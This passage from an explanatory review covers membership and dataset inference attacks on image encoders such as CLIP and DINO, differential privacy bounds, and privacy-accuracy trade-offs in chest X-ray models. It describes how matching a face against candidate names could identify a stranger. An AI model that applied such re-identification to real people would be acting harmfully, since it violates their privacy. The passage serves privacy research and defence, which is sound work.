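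Both results can be true because a person may appear in many pairs. Removing one of someone's 75 photographs would hardly affect whether CLIP can identify them by name, so each photograph's leave-one-out score could be close to zero even though removing all 75 might stop CLIP from identifying them. A small member gap for individual images is therefore weak evidence that a model reveals little about the people in them.

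An attacker who already has a person's name and photographs learns only that the person was in the training data. If she has just a face and a list of possible names, the same matching procedure could help her identify a stranger. She would need CLIP's text encoder, because an image encoder such as DINO can't process names. Hintersdorf and colleagues also suggest that people who suspect a company trained on their photographs could run the test on themselves and then ask for deletion.

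Running the test means giving the model photographs of someone's face, which a regulator may not be allowed to do. In *Membership Inference for Contrastive Pre-training Models with Text-only PII Queries*, Cheng, Ding and colleagues (2026) therefore use only the person's name. They start with random noise and repeatedly adjust it to bring CLIP's representation of the resulting image closer to its representation of the name. They do this several times, then measure how closely the representations match and how much the results vary. A name from the training data should give closer and more consistent matches.

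The method compares the name with strings of gibberish to decide what counts as unusual. Gibberish is a doubtful substitute for the names of people who were not in the training data. The words in "Mary Jones" occur in many captions, so CLIP may process the name differently from gibberish even if it never trained on a photograph of that Mary Jones. Real names known to be absent from training would make a better comparison. The method also requires access to the model's weights, whereas the earlier attack needs only its outputs.

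### Testing whether a dataset was used

An owner with thousands of images can combine the weak signals from each. Dziedzic, Duan and colleagues (2022), in *Dataset Inference for Self-Supervised Models*, developed such a test for companies that suspect someone has copied their encoder. An arbitrator splits the company's private training images in two and fits a statistical model to the suspect encoder's representations of one part. The arbitrator then checks whether this model fits the representations of the other part better than those of comparable unseen images, as it should if the encoder is a copy or was trained on the same data.

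Dziedzic and colleagues found that the difference was minimal for any one image but strong across many. A negative result is inconclusive, because a real difference may be too small to detect. The arbitrator also needs the private training images and full access to the encoders. The later test for masked models by Xie, Song and colleagues needs only the representations a service returns, and it checks for misuse of a dataset instead of theft of a model.

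Such tests need many images, which limits who can use them. Xie, Song and colleagues drew about 30,000 images from each group, enough to detect a gap of about 0.02 times the spread between images. If an owner had 100 images from each group and accepted a 5% risk of a false accusation, the gap would have to be about 0.35 times the spread for her to have an 80% chance of detecting real use. A stock photography company could plausibly detect a gap that an individual photographer could not.

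To get comparable non-members, the owner of a collection can keep a random sample of the images private when publishing the rest. A positive result would then be good evidence that someone trained a model on the collection, though it would not show which images they used.

### The guarantee from differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much one training record can change the probability of any outcome of training. Let D and D′ be datasets that differ by one record, M the training procedure and S any set of models it might produce. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

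$$P[M(D)\in S]\leq e^{\varepsilon}P[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

for every such D, D′ and S. The parameter ε sets the strength of the guarantee, with smaller values giving more protection, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. In practice, developers limit the size of each record's contribution to an update and then add random noise.

If S contains the models for which an attacker would answer "member", the definition becomes a limit on her true-positive rate:

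$$\text{TPR}\leq e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR}+\delta$$

Her membership advantage is at most (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1). The table gives the limits when δ is small enough to ignore. The last column assumes a prior 1 in 1,000 chance of membership.

| ε | Highest membership advantage | Highest TPR at 1% FPR | Highest chance after a positive test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 2.7% | 0.27% |
| 3 | 0.91 | 20% | 2.0% |
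| 6 | 0.995 | 99.8% | 29% |
| 9 | 0.9998 | 99.99% | 89% |

These limits hold for every record, however unusual, and for every attack, including those not yet invented. Training with ε = 9 can still reduce the measured risk, because real attacks may be much less successful than the limits allow, but the guarantee at that setting gives almost no protection against membership inference.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as a record. If a patient contributes five X-rays and ε is 1 for each image, the guarantee for the patient weakens to about ε = 5. Knolle and colleagues found that, at ε = 1, attacks on some patients with several records exceeded the limit for a single record. They recommend applying the guarantee to patients instead of images.

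The privacy guarantee does not limit what an encoder can reveal about a new image. DINO could match people's brain scans without having trained on them, so it had learned nothing from those people that private training could have removed.

### What privacy costs in accuracy

The private encoders that Zhu and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100 were nearly useless, but starting from a good pre-trained network can reduce the loss of performance considerably. In *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026) trained models to detect five findings in chest X-rays, using 591,884 images from five datasets. The models started from random weights or one of four pre-trained networks. The table gives the average diagnostic AUC, which measures how well a model separates X-rays with a finding from those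 without it.

| Starting point | No privacy | ε ≤ 9 | ε ≤ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 63.9% | 52.9% | 52.1% |
| ImageNet, with labels | 84.6% | 72.6% | 66.8% |
| DINOv3, without labels | 85.7% | 75.4% | 73.2% |
| Chest X-rays, with labels | 87.1% | 83.0% | 82.1% |
| Chest X-rays, with labels and privacy | 84.4% | 77.9% | 77.2% |

A private model that started from DINOv3 lost 12.5 points at the strictest setting, while one that started from ordinary pre-training on chest X-rays lost 5.1. Most of the loss had already occurred at ε ≤ 9. The DINOv3 model lost only another 2.2 points under the much stronger guarantee of ε ≤ 1, so a developer who accepts the loss at ε ≤ 9 has little reason to choose the weaker guarantee.

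In all but the last row, the guarantee covers only the X-rays used for fine-tuning. The patients whose X-rays went into ordinary pre-training have no protection, although their images produced the best results. Making that pre-training private as well lowered performance by about another five points. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues used labels for both kinds of pre-training on X-rays, so the drop could be different for private self-supervised pre-training on patients' images.

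Part of the loss may come from the final classifier rather than the encoder. *Differential privacy representation geometry for medical image analysis* (2026) reports that a model initialised from DINOv3 dropped from 89.5% to 75.6% under differential privacy at ε = 0.7, while a linear probe on the same encoder still reached 81.6%. The representations evidently still contained useful information, but training such a probe on patients' images without privacy protection would expose those patients again.

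### Why stopping early guarantees nothing

Stopping early lowered the success of several attacks by limiting how many times an encoder can fit each image, but it does not limit how much any one image can affect the weights. An attacker who knew the starting weights and every other image in a batch could calculate the first update with and without the target image, then check which result matched the actual update. Without added noise, even one update can in principle reveal whether an image was used in training.

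A developer also has to choose when to stop training, usually based on average accuracy or the result of a known attack. Knolle and colleagues kept the version of each model that did best on unseen data, which should have avoided ordinary overfitting, but some patients were still almost perfectly identifiable. A stronger attack could also find a signal that was missed by the attack used to choose the stopping point.

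Stopping early is more useful when combined with differential privacy. Each noisy update uses up some of the privacy allowance, so fewer updates with the same noise give a smaller ε. A developer can keep this stronger guarantee, or add less noise to each update and keep the original one.
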